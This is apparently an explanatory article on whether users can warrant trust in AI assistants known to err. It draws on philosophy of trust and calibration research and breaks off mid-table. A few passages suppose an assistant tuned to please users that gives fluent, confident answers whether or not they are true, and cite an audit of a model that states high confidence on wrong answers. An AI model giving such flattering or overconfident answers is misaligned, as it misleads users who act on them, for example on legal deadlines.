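# Warranted Trust in AI Assistants That Are Known to Make Errors

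## Trust, reliance and warrant

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. All AI assistants give some wrong answers, and many users know it. The problem of warranted trust is whether a user who knows this can still have good grounds for trusting the assistant, and what she may do with an answer that nobody has checked. The problem bears on two literatures, a philosophical one that deals mostly with trust between people and an experimental one on when people accept a machine's advice. They use the word "trust" differently.

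*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of elementary tasks, reports that even leading models can still fail at things people consider simple or routine. Suppose an assistant gets 4 answers in 100 wrong, and a user who knows this asks how long she has to appeal against a parking fine. The assistant answers 28 days. She can put the date in her calendar, look up the rule, or ignore the answer, but nothing on the screen shows whether it is correct.

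### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

To rely on something is to act on the supposition that it will perform, whatever one feels or believes about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* takes this idea from Richard Holton, for whom relying on an event means planning on the supposition that it will happen. A man who sets his alarm clock and goes to sleep relies on the clock. If the user writes the 28-day deadline in her calendar without checking it, she relies on the assistant, even if she feels uneasy about it.

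Trust adds an attitude to reliance. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of asking a neighbour to water your plants. You usually trust the neighbour as well as rely on them, so you may feel let down or even betrayed if they forget, whereas a broken alarm clock can only disappoint you. Most philosophers accept that trust is reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about what that factor is, and some of their accounts imply that nobody can trust an AI assistant.

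Trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing and does not depend on anyone's attitude. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, describes parents who refused the MMR vaccine because they wrongly thought it riskier than measles. Their suspicion did not make the vaccine less safe. Trustworthiness is also nearly always limited to particular tasks. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, notes that someone might trust a family doctor to treat a sore throat but not a heart attack. Similarly, an assistant that is excellent at arithmetic may be poor on parking law.

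In experiments, "trust" generally means the attitude alone, which researchers often measure with a questionnaire, while "reliance" means observed behaviour. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 empirical studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) add that people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload. Inferring trust from reliance is therefore risky. O'Neill's test is whether people have an alternative. People who seriously mistrust tap water boil it or buy bottled water, so drinking it unboiled is some evidence of trust. If they have no other option, drinking it shows very little either way.

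Trust and reliance also differ in the reasons we have for them. According to *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance*, we rely for reasons that show relying to be worthwhile, but we do not trust because trusting would be worthwhile. A user with two minutes to spare and a small fine at stake has a practical reason to act on the 28-day answer, but her hurry gives her no reason to think the assistant more trustworthy.

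### Three senses of "warranted"

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on trust uses "warranted" in three senses. Trust is *justified* when it is rational, for example because it rests on good evidence. It is *well-grounded* when the trusted party is trustworthy. It is *plausible* when the conditions that trust requires exist. Those conditions do not exist between people who feel only antagonism toward each other.

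Trust can be justified or well grounded without being both, because justification (on the evidence-based reading) depends on the user's evidence, while grounding depends on what the assistant is like. Suppose a user has read a careful, honest test of an assistant that reports 4 errors in 100, but the maker has since swapped in a worse model without telling anyone. Her trust is justified but misplaced. Her brother used the assistant before the swap. He had seen no test and trusted it because the prose was fluent and his friends all used it. His trust was well placed, but he had no good reason for it. O'Neill considers an advertising claim that also appeals to popularity, that 50,000 consumers of a biscuit cannot be wrong, and replies that "they jolly well can".

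O'Neill is mainly interested in how trust is grounded. On this view, trust is valuable to those who place it only if they place it well. O'Neill's example of badly placed trust is the professionals who handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Whether any of them were justified in trusting him is a separate question, which depends on the evidence they had at the time, not on the size of the loss.

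If trust requires a party with a will, or with commitments to keep, then trust in an AI assistant may not be plausible, however good its test results are. In that case, the user could only rely on the assistant.

An assistant can deserve its reputation for being right 96 times in 100 and still be wrong about a particular parking fine. The Stanford entry holds that justified trust minimizes the danger in trusting and that well-grounded trust eliminates it. That may be true of a friend who will certainly keep a promise, but it fits a fallible assistant badly. O'Neill allows for such errors in her lectures, where she argues that we need trust precisely because guarantees are incomplete, so some of it will inevitably be misplaced. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an account on which trusting someone with a task is like an archer's shot, which misses if the task isn't done. On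 that account, a user's trust in a wrong answer misses even if the assistant has an excellent record.

### Error rate, confidence and hedges

An error rate is the share of questions in a stated set that an assistant answers incorrectly. The set is part of the definition because an error rate of 4 in 100 on general knowledge is a different fact from the same rate on local parking rules.

Assistants can also express confidence or doubt about an individual answer. *Verbalized confidence* is how sure the assistant says it is, in a number ("80%") or in words ("fairly confident"). A *hedge* is a phrase that marks an answer as uncertain, such as "I'm not sure". *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes both from the probabilities that a language model computes internally for each fragment of text it produces. These internal probabilities,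 which ordinary users do not see, can match the model's accuracy while the verbalized figure does not, or the reverse.

Confidence is useful to the extent that it has calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and accuracy, so answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Discrimination* is how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

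An assistant's confidence can be perfectly calibrated without discriminating at all between right and wrong answers. Suppose the assistant is right 96% of the time and labels every answer "96% sure." Its calibration is perfect, but the 28-day answer carries the same label as every other answer, right or wrong, so the label gives the user only the error rate, which she already knew. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, make the same point with a constant confidence of 0.6. They extend it to hedges, since a model that hedges every answer gives no information about any particular one. They distinguish knowing the average error rate from knowing which answers are errors.

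### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Researchers usually measure calibration by *expected calibration error*, or ECE. They sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving each bin weight in proportion to its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

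Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence in the bin. A value of zero means perfect calibration.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the common measure of discrimination. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet that, when one right answer and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often you would win this bet, so 1 means always and 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. A tie conventionally counts as half a win.

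The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate how the two measures behave. Three versions of the assistant answer the same 1,000 questions and get the same 40 wrong.

| Confidence attached to the answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| "96%" on all 1,000 | 0 | 0.50 |
| "99%" on 900 (891 right), "69%" on 100 (69 right) | 0 | 0.85 |
| "60%" on the same 900, "30%" on the same 100 | 0.39 | 0.85 |

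With the constant 96%, a right answer always ties with a wrong one. In the middle row, 31 of the 40 errors fall among the 100 answers marked 69%, so a right answer beats a wrong one in about 72% of draws and ties in about 26%. Counting each tie as half a win gives 0.85, the top of the 0.70 to 0.85 range that Yona and colleagues found in published results on realistic factual questions. If the parking question is like the others in the set, the 28-day answer has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong when it is marked 99%, and a 31 in 100 chance when it is marked 69%. How useful that information is to the user depends on how bad a mistake would be and how hard it is to look the rule up.

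The bottom row subtracts 39 points from every figure. The order of the answers stays the same, so AUROC does not change, but the figures can no longer be taken literally. *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* gives a medical example of the same failure, in which a model predicted risks of 7% and 1% for two patients whose observed risks were 70% and 10%. The model ranked the patients correctly, but a doctor who took its figures literally would badly underestimate the danger to both.

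Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that ECE depends on how the analyst draws the bins, and that a model can push it toward zero simply by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence every time, as the constant 96% version does. The *Brier score* is harder to lower this way. It is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. It is 0.038 for the constant version and 0.030 for the one in the middle row.

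Researchers disagree somewhat about whether calibration or discrimination deserves priority. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC, a measure of discrimination, less useful for deployment because it ignores whether the confidence scores are meaningful. Yona and colleagues recommend putting discrimination first, and *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC partly because verbalized confidence is often on the wrong scale. Yona and colleagues seem to have the better case for a user who already knows the error rate, because confidence scores can have a perfect ECE and still give her no new information. She also needs calibration if she wants to weigh the stated confidence against the consequences of being wrong.

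Something close to the constant label occurs in practice. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a language model that runs on users' own devices, reports a mean verbalized confidence of 98.8 out of 100 on factual questions. That confidence separated correct from incorrect answers at or slightly below chance level (AUROC 0.471). The model was also poorly calibrated, with 67.9% of its factual answers both wrong and stated with a confidence of 80 or more.

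### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance is accepting wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. Both are behaviors, whatever the person feels about the system. Ibrahim and colleagues also count it as overreliance when someone gives a system a task it should not have, and they connect the two terms with Parasuraman and Riley's "misuse" and "disuse" (1997), from research on automation. *Appropriate reliance*, the goal in most experiments, is accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

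Studies differ in which cases they count as overreliance. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment with teams answering questions alongside AI systems, counts only cases where people had the right answer and gave it up for the AI's wrong one. This happened in 1.7% of the cases where they started out right, while they missed 3.9% of their opportunities to be helped. A user who had no idea how long she had to appeal and took a wrong figure from the assistant would be overrelying under the broader definition, but not under this one.

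Whether reliance counts as appropriate depends on whether the answer turned out to be right. If an assistant errs 4 times in 100, a user who accepts every answer overrelies 4 times and never underrelies. If she rejects every answer, she underrelies 96 times. To avoid both, she would have to identify the 4 wrong answers, which she can't do from the error rate alone. Accepting an answer can therefore be reasonable at the time and still count as overreliance, much as trust can be justified but misplaced. Conversely, Raees and Papangelis observe that people who follow every suggestion of a highly accurate system may get good results while merely complying with it.

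*Calibrated trust* is a less demanding standard. It requires only that a user's level of trust match what the system can do, however the match came about. A user who expects about 4 wrong answers in 100 from this assistant meets this standard, even if she cannot identify any of them.

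## Whether an assistant can be trusted or only relied on

A user can know how many wrong answers to expect from an assistant and still be unable to trust it, if trust requires something that no assistant has. Many philosophers think it does. *Caveat Usor* (2023) contrasts them with "trust enthusiasts", who want developers to build trustworthy AI and think that we should trust it once they have. The philosophers' argument usually runs like this:

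1. Anything you trust can betray you, whereas something you merely rely on can only disappoint you.
2. Only something with goodwill, commitments, or some responsiveness to the fact that you are counting on it can betray you.
3. AI assistants have none of these.
4. Therefore, you can rely on an AI assistant but you cannot trust it.

The argument does not depend on how often the assistant is wrong, so if the argument is sound, it also rules out trust in an assistant that has never made a mistake.

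### Betrayal and disappointment

The link between trust and betrayal comes from Annette Baier, whose 1986 paper shaped most later work. Her test for trust is whether it would be fitting to feel betrayed when someone lets you down. Nguyen applies this test to two people in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*. If someone who happens to pass your door at the same time every day doesn't appear, you can only be disappointed, but you can feel betrayed by someone who promised to knock and didn't.

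Some cases of trust seem to be exceptions to Baier's test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions parents who half expect trouble but lend a teenager the car in the hope that this will make the teenager more responsible. If the car comes back dented, they are disappointed but hardly betrayed. *Trustworthy AI* (Kelp and Simion 2024) points out that people trust in God while believing that God could never betray them. These cases suggest that the test is too strict, but they give little reason to think AI assistants can be trusted, because teenagers have a will and so does God as believers conceive of him. A critic of trust in AI can give up the test and still hold that we can trust only things that have a will.

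### Goodwill, commitment and being counted on

Philosophers who accept Baier's test disagree about when it is fitting to feel betrayed. Baier's answer was that it is fitting when you relied on someone to act out of goodwill and they acted out of selfishness or indifference instead. O'Neill objects that you can trust a doctor simply for being professional. Relying on someone's goodwill also seems not to be enough for trust. Richard Holton observed that a con artist relies on your goodwill to get your money without trusting you.

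Russell Hardin argued that trustworthy people act out of self-interest, counting your interests among their own because they want to maintain their relationship with you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around for his sexual daydreams. He meets Hardin's definition, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his reason.

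Holton located the difference between trust and reliance in the attitude of the person who trusts. Someone who trusts takes what Holton calls the participant stance, treating the other party as a person responsible for their actions, and is ready to feel betrayed if let down. Karen Jones objected that this does not explain when feeling betrayed is justified, because people sometimes fail by accident. Jones's own early account required both goodwill and being moved by the thought that someone is counting on you. Jones later dropped the goodwill requirement, so a trustworthy person is one who treats your dependence on them as a reason to act. But we seem to trust many people who don't know we are counting on them.

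Katherine Hawley holds that you trust someone to do something if you believe they have a commitment to do it and you rely on them to meet it, whatever their motive. Kelp and Simion retell her example of a colleague who always brings extra sandwiches to work. You can predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but you have no right to feel betrayed if he doesn't, because he never committed to bringing them. Andrew Kirton's counterexample is an enlisted man in the water after a shipwreck who trusted his navy rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, and felt betrayed when they followed it.

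Suppose a careful friend told the user that she had 28 days to appeal the parking fine, when the right figure was 14. The friend has made an honest mistake, so Jones's point about accidents applies: the user may be disappointed, but the friend has not betrayed her. So if an assistant's wrong answer is no betrayal either, we can't infer from that whether she could trust the assistant. To decide that, we need to know whether an assistant could do *anything* that would betray her, as the friend could by inventing a date to get rid of her.

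Hawley's account supports the same conclusion for a different reason. Hawley holds that trustworthy people avoid commitments they are not competent to fulfil. A friend who warns that she gets about 4 in 100 of these questions wrong has committed herself to a good record, and one wrong date does not break that commitment. If an assistant could have commitments, a published error rate would limit them in the same way.

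So an error within the published rate disappoints the user, who planned around the date, but it is not a betrayal. It gives her no reason to be disappointed in the assistant's record, which is about what she expected, though finding 10 errors in 100 answers would.

### The case against trusting AI

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies the argument to AI in detail. It responds to the European Commission's expert group on AI, which wanted people to be able to trust the technology itself as well as its makers. Ryan lists five components of trust between people: confidence that the other party will do something, belief in their competence, vulnerability to what they do, the possibility of betrayal, and a belief about their motive. AI can satisfy the first three, since we can be confident in a self-driving car, believe it competent and depend on it for our safety.

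Ryan thinks AI does not meet the conditions for trust that concern motive and betrayal. If trust requires goodwill, the trusted party must care about you, and an AI system cares about nothing because it feels nothing. If trust requires living up to what one ought to do, the trusted party must be an appropriate target of blame, which a machine is not. The remaining account, which Ryan calls the rational account, treats trust as just a prediction from past behaviour that someone will perform. AI can meet that standard, but Ryan says it is a standard for reliance rather than trust.

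To show this, Ryan borrows a case from Nancy Potter about a sexist employer who treats his female staff well because he fears legal sanctions. This is a different employer from the one in the objection to Hardin. His staff can predict his conduct and rely on it. But if they know why he treats them well, they do not trust him, and he could disappoint them but not betray them. The rational account implies that they can trust him, which Ryan thinks is plainly wrong.

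The example of the employer shows that good conduct is not enough for trust between people, but it is less clear that it shows anything about machines. His staff withhold their trust because his good behaviour conceals a bad motive. An assistant without motives has no bad ones, so the example leaves open whether a reliable thing without motives could deserve trust. Ryan needs the further claim that trust requires a good motive, which the replies to his argument deny.

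### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Nguyen keeps Baier's test but denies that only agents can betray us. Climbers talk about trusting a rope, and people who have lived through earthquakes talk about being betrayed by the ground. Nguyen thinks they mean it. On this account, to trust a source on some subject is to have an attitude of not questioning what it says about that subject. You are disposed to accept what it says and also to resist reopening the matter, though strong enough evidence can still make you reopen it.

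The account separates trust from reliance. After a car hit Nguyen head-on, Nguyen relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of their intentions, but could no longer stop worrying about them, and so no longer trusted them. By the same standard, a user who acts on the 28-day answer but keeps worrying about it does not trust the assistant.

Nguyen argues that an object's failure can feel like betrayal because, by not questioning the object, we make it part of how we think and act. We feel betrayed by our own memory when it starts to fail, although memory has no goodwill and has promised us nothing. A phone or a car's steering can become part of us in a similar way, but a bookshelf usually doesn't, so its collapse is only annoying.

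A defender of the original argument could reply that this is not what Baier meant by betrayal. Nguyen concedes that objects are not open to moral criticism and calls the reaction to their failure a kind of alienation. The defender could then restrict "betrayal" to the moral kind and still conclude that nobody can trust an assistant in that sense. I think this is correct, but it does not address the attitude Nguyen describes, which many users plainly have toward their assistants.

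Nguyen's example of Esi, a memory researcher, shows that it is at least possible for that attitude to be appropriate toward a source known to err. Esi studies how fallible memory is and accepts that her own is fallible too. She still trusts it, in that she never questions a particular memory, such as the time of her doctor's appointment. Our user could likewise know that 4 answers in 100 are wrong and still accept each one without questioning it. Nguyen adds that this can be sensible because nobody has the time or attention to question everything.

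Esi has no practical alternative to trusting most of her memories, but the user can check the assistant's answer by looking up the parking rule in two minutes. Nguyen points out that errors also spread more easily when nobody questions them. If a plan rests on ten unquestioned answers and the errors are independent, there is about a one in three chance that at least one is wrong. Trust of this kind is limited to a subject and comes in degrees, so the user could reasonably stop questioning the assistant about film trivia and keep questioning it about legal deadlines. Nguyen calls people who drop their guard too readily "gullible", including those who are too quick to build a new technology into their lives.

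### Obligations that come from a function

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, use obligations to distinguish trustworthiness from reliability. On their account, being trustworthy at a task means having a strong disposition to meet one's obligations to do it. AI systems have obligations because they have functions, and anything with a function can work as it should or fail to. For example, a heart ought to pump blood, even though it has no will and has made no promises.

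Functions come from both design and history. A knife's function is to cut because its designer intended it to cut, and because knives have cut well in the past, which benefited people and helps explain why knives still exist. Where design and history conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to history. For example, designers might make a cancer-detecting system crash whenever it encounters a common type of tumour. The system would do what they intended, but it would not be trustworthy, because systems of that kind exist to find tumours.

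In their later paper, Kelp and Simion use this account to answer the argument from betrayal. They suggest that betrayal and disappointment involve different kinds of expectation. We only predict the colleague's sandwiches, but we are entitled to expect a promised knock on the door. Functions also entitle us to expect things of AI systems, so AI systems can betray us. Kelp and Simion reply that anyone who denies this must also hold that people are mistaken about their own attitudes when they say they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust the neighbour's wreck.

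On Simion and Kelp's account, context determines which tasks are relevant and how strong an assistant's disposition to answer correctly must be for each. Both depend partly on the practical interests of the people talking. "This assistant is trustworthy" could therefore be true when friends are settling a pub quiz and false when one of them is about to miss a legal deadline, although the assistant is right 96 times in 100 in both cases. This is plausible, but the account doesn't settle whether 96 is enough for the user's parking fine. She has to work that out from how much a mistake would harm her.

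The account is also ambiguous about individual errors. In the later paper, a thing with a function ought to fulfil it whenever it is working normally in normal conditions. Taken strictly, this means that every wrong answer to an ordinary question breaks a norm, and the assistant would betray its users 4 times in 100 while performing as advertised. The earlier paper requires only that the thing work in a way that fulfils its function "reliably enough" in normal conditions. That version fits a fallible assistant better, because an error within an acceptable rate can occur without a malfunction.

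A more serious problem is that a system's function may not be what its users want from it. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, doubts that the account extends beyond cases like cancer detection. Carter's example is YouTube's recommender system, whose function is to keep people watching. It could do this perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories, and the account would then count it as maximally trustworthy. Kelp and Simion accept that it would be trustworthy at keeping people watching, and compare it to a trustworthy gang member who carries out the killings his boss orders. They add that it would not be trustworthy at preventing conspiracy theories, since that is not its function.

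This answer is consistent, but it raises a problem for assistants. Suppose an assistant stays on the market mainly because people enjoy its answers. By Simion and Kelp's historical test, pleasing people might then be one of its functions, and a fluent, confident "28 days" could fulfil that function whether or not it was true. The assistant's trustworthiness should therefore reassure the user only if she knows that it is trustworthy *at giving correct answers*.

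### Trust as relying without monitoring

Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, treat trust as reliance with little or no monitoring, which avoids the question of betrayal. They distinguish three forms. Simple trust is a disposition to rely on a system without monitoring it and without any belief about its trustworthiness. Reflective trust is the belief that the system is trustworthy, without that disposition. Paradigmatic trust combines the two. In the best case, the system's trustworthiness causes a justified belief in it, and that belief causes the person to monitor less.

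If our user reads a careful test of the assistant and therefore writes down the deadline without checking it, her trust is paradigmatic. If she believes the test but still looks up every deadline, she has only reflective trust. Ferrario and Loi give the example of a careful physician with reflective trust, who thinks a medical AI is useful but keeps checking for errors that a skilled doctor should notice. They accept that even a reliable process sometimes makes mistakes, so a wrong answer within the published error rate is consistent with everything the user believed about the assistant. Their account does not include betrayal, so the error does not count as one.

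Baier's followers would say that Ferrario and Loi have described a kind of reliance and called it trust, since most of us rely on our alarm clocks without monitoring them. The Stanford Encyclopedia also says that beyond some point, the more you monitor people, the less you trust them, but it doesn't follow that everyone who refrains from monitoring trusts. Ferrario and Loi partly allow for this. On their account, a physician who wishes he were free to supervise the system, but isn't, does not have warranted paradigmatic trust in it, even if he correctly believes it to be trustworthy. The remaining disagreement is largely about the word "trust", and their definition has the practical advantage that researchers can measure monitoring.

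Their most useful idea for a fallible assistant is that what we trust may be a person and a system together. They imagine a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI about a skin lesion. An explanation method shows that the AI's prediction rested mainly on parts of the image far from the lesion, and the dermatologist overrules it. The patient has good reason to trust this pair because the doctor does not trust the AI completely. Similarly, a motorist who takes her fine to an advice worker has more reason to trust the advice if the worker looks up any deadline the assistant gives.

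### Systems that nobody can explain

The dermatologist could catch the error because there was an explanation to look at. Some philosophers think trust is inappropriate without one. According to *AI, Trust and Reliability* (Robertson, 2025), Baron claims in *Trust, Explainability and AI* (2025) that we can appropriately trust unexplainable systems if we have a sound inductive basis for doing so, while Ning Fan holds that the opacity of these systems disqualifies them from being trusted. Robertson thinks Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows.

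For the parking fine, the assistant's record would be a sound inductive basis only if the test covered local rules. If it did not, an explanation might help by showing which rule the assistant had applied. An explanation is much less important for judging the record as a whole. Ferrario and Loi argue that testing can establish reliability without explanation, and that an explainable system tested on limited data deserves no more confidence than an opaque one that has succeeded in far more cases, and more varied ones. Simion and Kelp would say the importance of an explanation depends on what the system is for. People need to know why a credit-scoring system turned them down so that they can improve their score, whereas most patients would gain little understanding from an account of how a diagnostic system works.

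### Trusting the makers

Another response is to accept that nobody can trust an assistant and to trust the people behind it instead. Ryan uses the example of eBay, whose customers rely on the website and its algorithms but trust the company and its staff to protect them from fraud. Sanford Goldberg similarly suggests that when a product such as your phone fails, the betrayal you feel is really directed at the manufacturer. Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, requires both that the technology be reliable and that the other agents involved be trustworthy. von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, also recommends concentrating on the social and technical setting around AI as well as the artifact.

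On this approach, the people who make an assistant can betray its users by misleading them. A maker that honestly publishes an error rate of 4 in 100 does not betray anyone when the assistant makes one of those errors. It would betray its users if it knew the true rate was 10 in 100, or if it switched to a worse model without telling them and left the old figure on its website.

Nguyen argues that trust in makers cannot replace trust in the thing itself, for two reasons. First, makers often do not understand or control what their systems do, particularly systems built by machine learning. Second, whether to trust a particular object is often a separate question from whether to trust its manufacturer. A climber needs to know whether an old rope will still hold, and the manufacturer's good intentions don't guarantee that it will. Likewise, an honest company can produce an assistant that is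 bad at parking law.

The lack of understanding also raises the question of whether makers can take responsibility at all. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, disagrees with Koskinen and thinks that people can take appropriate responsibility for what opaque AI systems do in science. That seems right at least for an assistant's error rate. A company may be unable to explain why its assistant answered "28 days", but it can test the assistant, publish the result honestly and withdraw the product if the result is bad.

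### Who answers for errors, and what the user needs to know

Ryan's main practical worry is that if we call AI trustworthy, its makers will escape responsibility for the harm it does. Andreas Matthias had argued that nobody controls a learning machine enough to be fairly held responsible for its actions. Ryan finds this absurd in practice, since it would allow a car manufacturer to deny responsibility for a crash its own software caused. Ryan thinks responsibility should stay with the companies, and to some extent with governments and the people who put the systems to use.

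Someone who thinks that we can trust AI can agree with all of this. On Kelp and Simion's account, an assistant can fall short of what it ought to do without being to blame, just as a heart can. They add that moral norms govern how people use and modify these systems. So we can decide who should answer for an error before philosophers agree about trust. If the user misses her deadline because the published error rate was false, the maker should answer for it. If the rate was accurate and she knew that relying on the assistant for deadlines was risky, she bears some of the responsibility, although Ryan would probably leave more of it with the maker, whose duty is to ensure that its products do no harm.

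Even if people can only rely on assistants, a good record may not be enough evidence for the user. The employer who fears the law has an excellent record, but his staff could infer very little from it about how he would behave if the law changed. We care about people's motives partly because they help us predict what people will do in situations that their record does not cover. An assistant may have no motives, but its record has the same limitation. If its maker has tuned it to please users, good results on questions where the pleasing answer is also correct are weak evidence of how it will do on other questions. The user therefore needs to know that the tests included questions like hers and that the assistant she is using is still the one that was tested. She has to take the maker's word for much of this, so even if she merely relies on the assistant, she needs evidence that its maker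 is trustworthy.

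## What makes trust warranted when some errors are certain

Calibrated trust, the standard that a user's trust should match what the system can do, comes from research on automation. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) sets out this standard and defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help you achieve your goals when you are uncertain and vulnerable.

### Matching trust to capability

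Lee and See associate too much trust with misuse of automation and too little with disuse. They take both terms from Parasuraman and Riley, who warn in *Humans and Automation* that misuse can lead people to monitor a system badly or make biased decisions. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

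*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) treats calibrated trust, which avoids both misuse and disuse, as the ideal. But suppose a user has read nothing about our assistant and assumes that all computer programs are wrong about 4 times in 100. Her trust matches the assistant's error rate only by luck, and she would assume the same rate for an assistant that was wrong 30 times in 100.

One problem with her trust is its poor *resolution*, Lee and See's term for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. On a graph of trust against capability, calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, while hers is a flat line that crosses the diagonal at one point. Lee and See also want trust to be specific to each function and to change as the system does, so that a user would trust the assistant less after a bad update.

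Trust that matches an assistant's reliability only by luck can be a problem even if the user gets the same answers as someone with good reasons for trust. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes one patient who trusts an excellent physician only because the physician is a remote friend of the patient's sister-in-law, and another who trusts a good medical AI because it is convenient. Both get sound treatment, but people who trust without scrutiny are likely to trust bad physicians and bad systems too. This objection is to a habit, so it has little force against someone who will only ever use one assistant that never changes. Few users are in that position, because makers keep replacing their models.

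### Trust in a stated contract

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, rule out lucky matches by defining warranted trust partly by its cause. They adapt Hawley's view of trust as commitment and hold that all trust in AI is trust in a *contract*, a behaviour that the user expects the system to maintain. A contract can concern accuracy, privacy or the equal treatment of different groups. It also includes the context, since a medical classifier may do well on patients like those in its training data and badly on others.

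On this account, you trust a system to keep a contract if you believe it can and accept being vulnerable to what it does. You must also see a risk, so someone who already knows the parking rule and asks the assistant out of curiosity is not trusting it.

Jacovi and colleagues think that even "trust that the model is correct" needs clarifying. They compare two models that sort cases into two classes, each with 50% accuracy. One guesses at random. For the other, an explanation of its behaviour shows that it does better on some kinds of case, such as scoring the credit of certain groups of people, so its users can anticipate when it will be wrong. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness is trust that the patterns separating its right answers from its wrong ones are available to the user, not trust in its general performance.

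The same contrast can arise with good assistants. Suppose two assistants each get 40 of the same 1,000 questions wrong. One makes its errors at random, while the other makes 36 of them on the 100 questions about local rules. A user who knows this can check those 100 answers and accept the other 900, of which only 4 are wrong. If she checked 100 of the first assistant's answers, she would catch 4 errors on average and miss 36.

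This example shows that knowing the pattern is valuable, but Jacovi and colleagues' conclusion is too strong. If an assistant made one error in 100,000 answers, users could have excellent grounds for trusting it to be correct even if nobody could predict the error. It is simpler to say that there are two contracts, one to keep errors below a certain rate and one to make errors only where users can predict them, and that an assistant can keep either without the other.

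### A contract that allows for errors

If the contract is "always right", our assistant will break it. Assuming that errors are independent, the chance that it answers 100 questions without a mistake is

$$0.96^{100} \approx 0.017,$$

or less than 2%. Anyone who knows the error rate has no business believing in this contract. The assistant can keep a contract to be "wrong at most 4 times in 100 on such questions", though what that means needs some care. If it applied to every batch of 100 answers, an assistant with a long-run error rate of exactly 4% would often break it by bad luck. The chance of 5 or more errors in a batch is

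$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{100}{k}\,0.04^{k}\,0.96^{100-k} \approx 0.37.$$

So the contract should specify a long-run error rate. No single error would then break it, and even five errors in a batch would be weak evidence that the assistant has broken it. But an assistant that kept the contract would make ten or more errors in fewer than 1 batch in 100, so a user who found that many would have good reason to stop trusting it.

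A contract of this kind puts the user at a disadvantage because she can't complain that a wrong deadline broke it. Under the contract, a wrong film date is also as bad as a wrong legal deadline. And because the contract covers a set of questions, it doesn't show how much warrant she has for acting on any one answer.

A user can trust an assistant under one contract and distrust it under another, for example by questioning its answers about legal deadlines but not about film trivia. Jacovi and colleagues count distrust as warranted when the system's inability to keep a contract causes it. They think that an AI system that can be trusted in every relevant respect may be prohibitively difficult to build, and that warranted distrust makes an imperfect one useful.

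### Trust that would change if the assistant did

Jacovi and colleagues call trust *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Trust meets this condition if changing the system's ability to keep the contract could change the user's trust. Trust in a trustworthy system can therefore still be unwarranted, if something other than its trustworthiness causes the user to trust it.

Their example is a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. She will often be right, because a company with a large budget can pay for both a good model and a good interface. But polish does not make a model accurate. If the company put a worse model behind the same interface, she would trust it just as much, so her trust is unwarranted even while the model is good. They cite a study by Ghassemi and others in which an interface could increase doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly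 improving their accuracy.

Jacovi and colleagues contrast this with sociology, where they say trust counts as justified if the trusted party did not betray it. That standard would be odd for our assistant, because a user who trusted it for the same reasons every time would be justified on 96 answers and unjustified on the other 4.

They also propose an experiment for measuring warrant:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
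2. Make the system more or less trustworthy, for example by handicapping it or by replacing it with an oracle.
3. Measure their trust again.

Researchers can test whether users' trust is warranted by changing how trustworthy the assistant is. The more users' trust changes in response, the more of it was warranted. Jacovi and colleagues say that methods for doing this are underdeveloped, though they cite an experiment by Kaur and others which found that even data scientists can develop unwarranted trust.

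They treat warranted trust as another name for calibrated trust, but the two can come apart. Suppose the assistant's true error rate rises from 4 in 100 to 10, and three users estimate it before and after:

| User | Errors expected per 100, before | Errors expected per 100, after |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes that every program makes 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Believes an honest test, repeated after the change | 4 | 10 |
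| Reads the same tests but always subtracts 3 | 1 | 7 |

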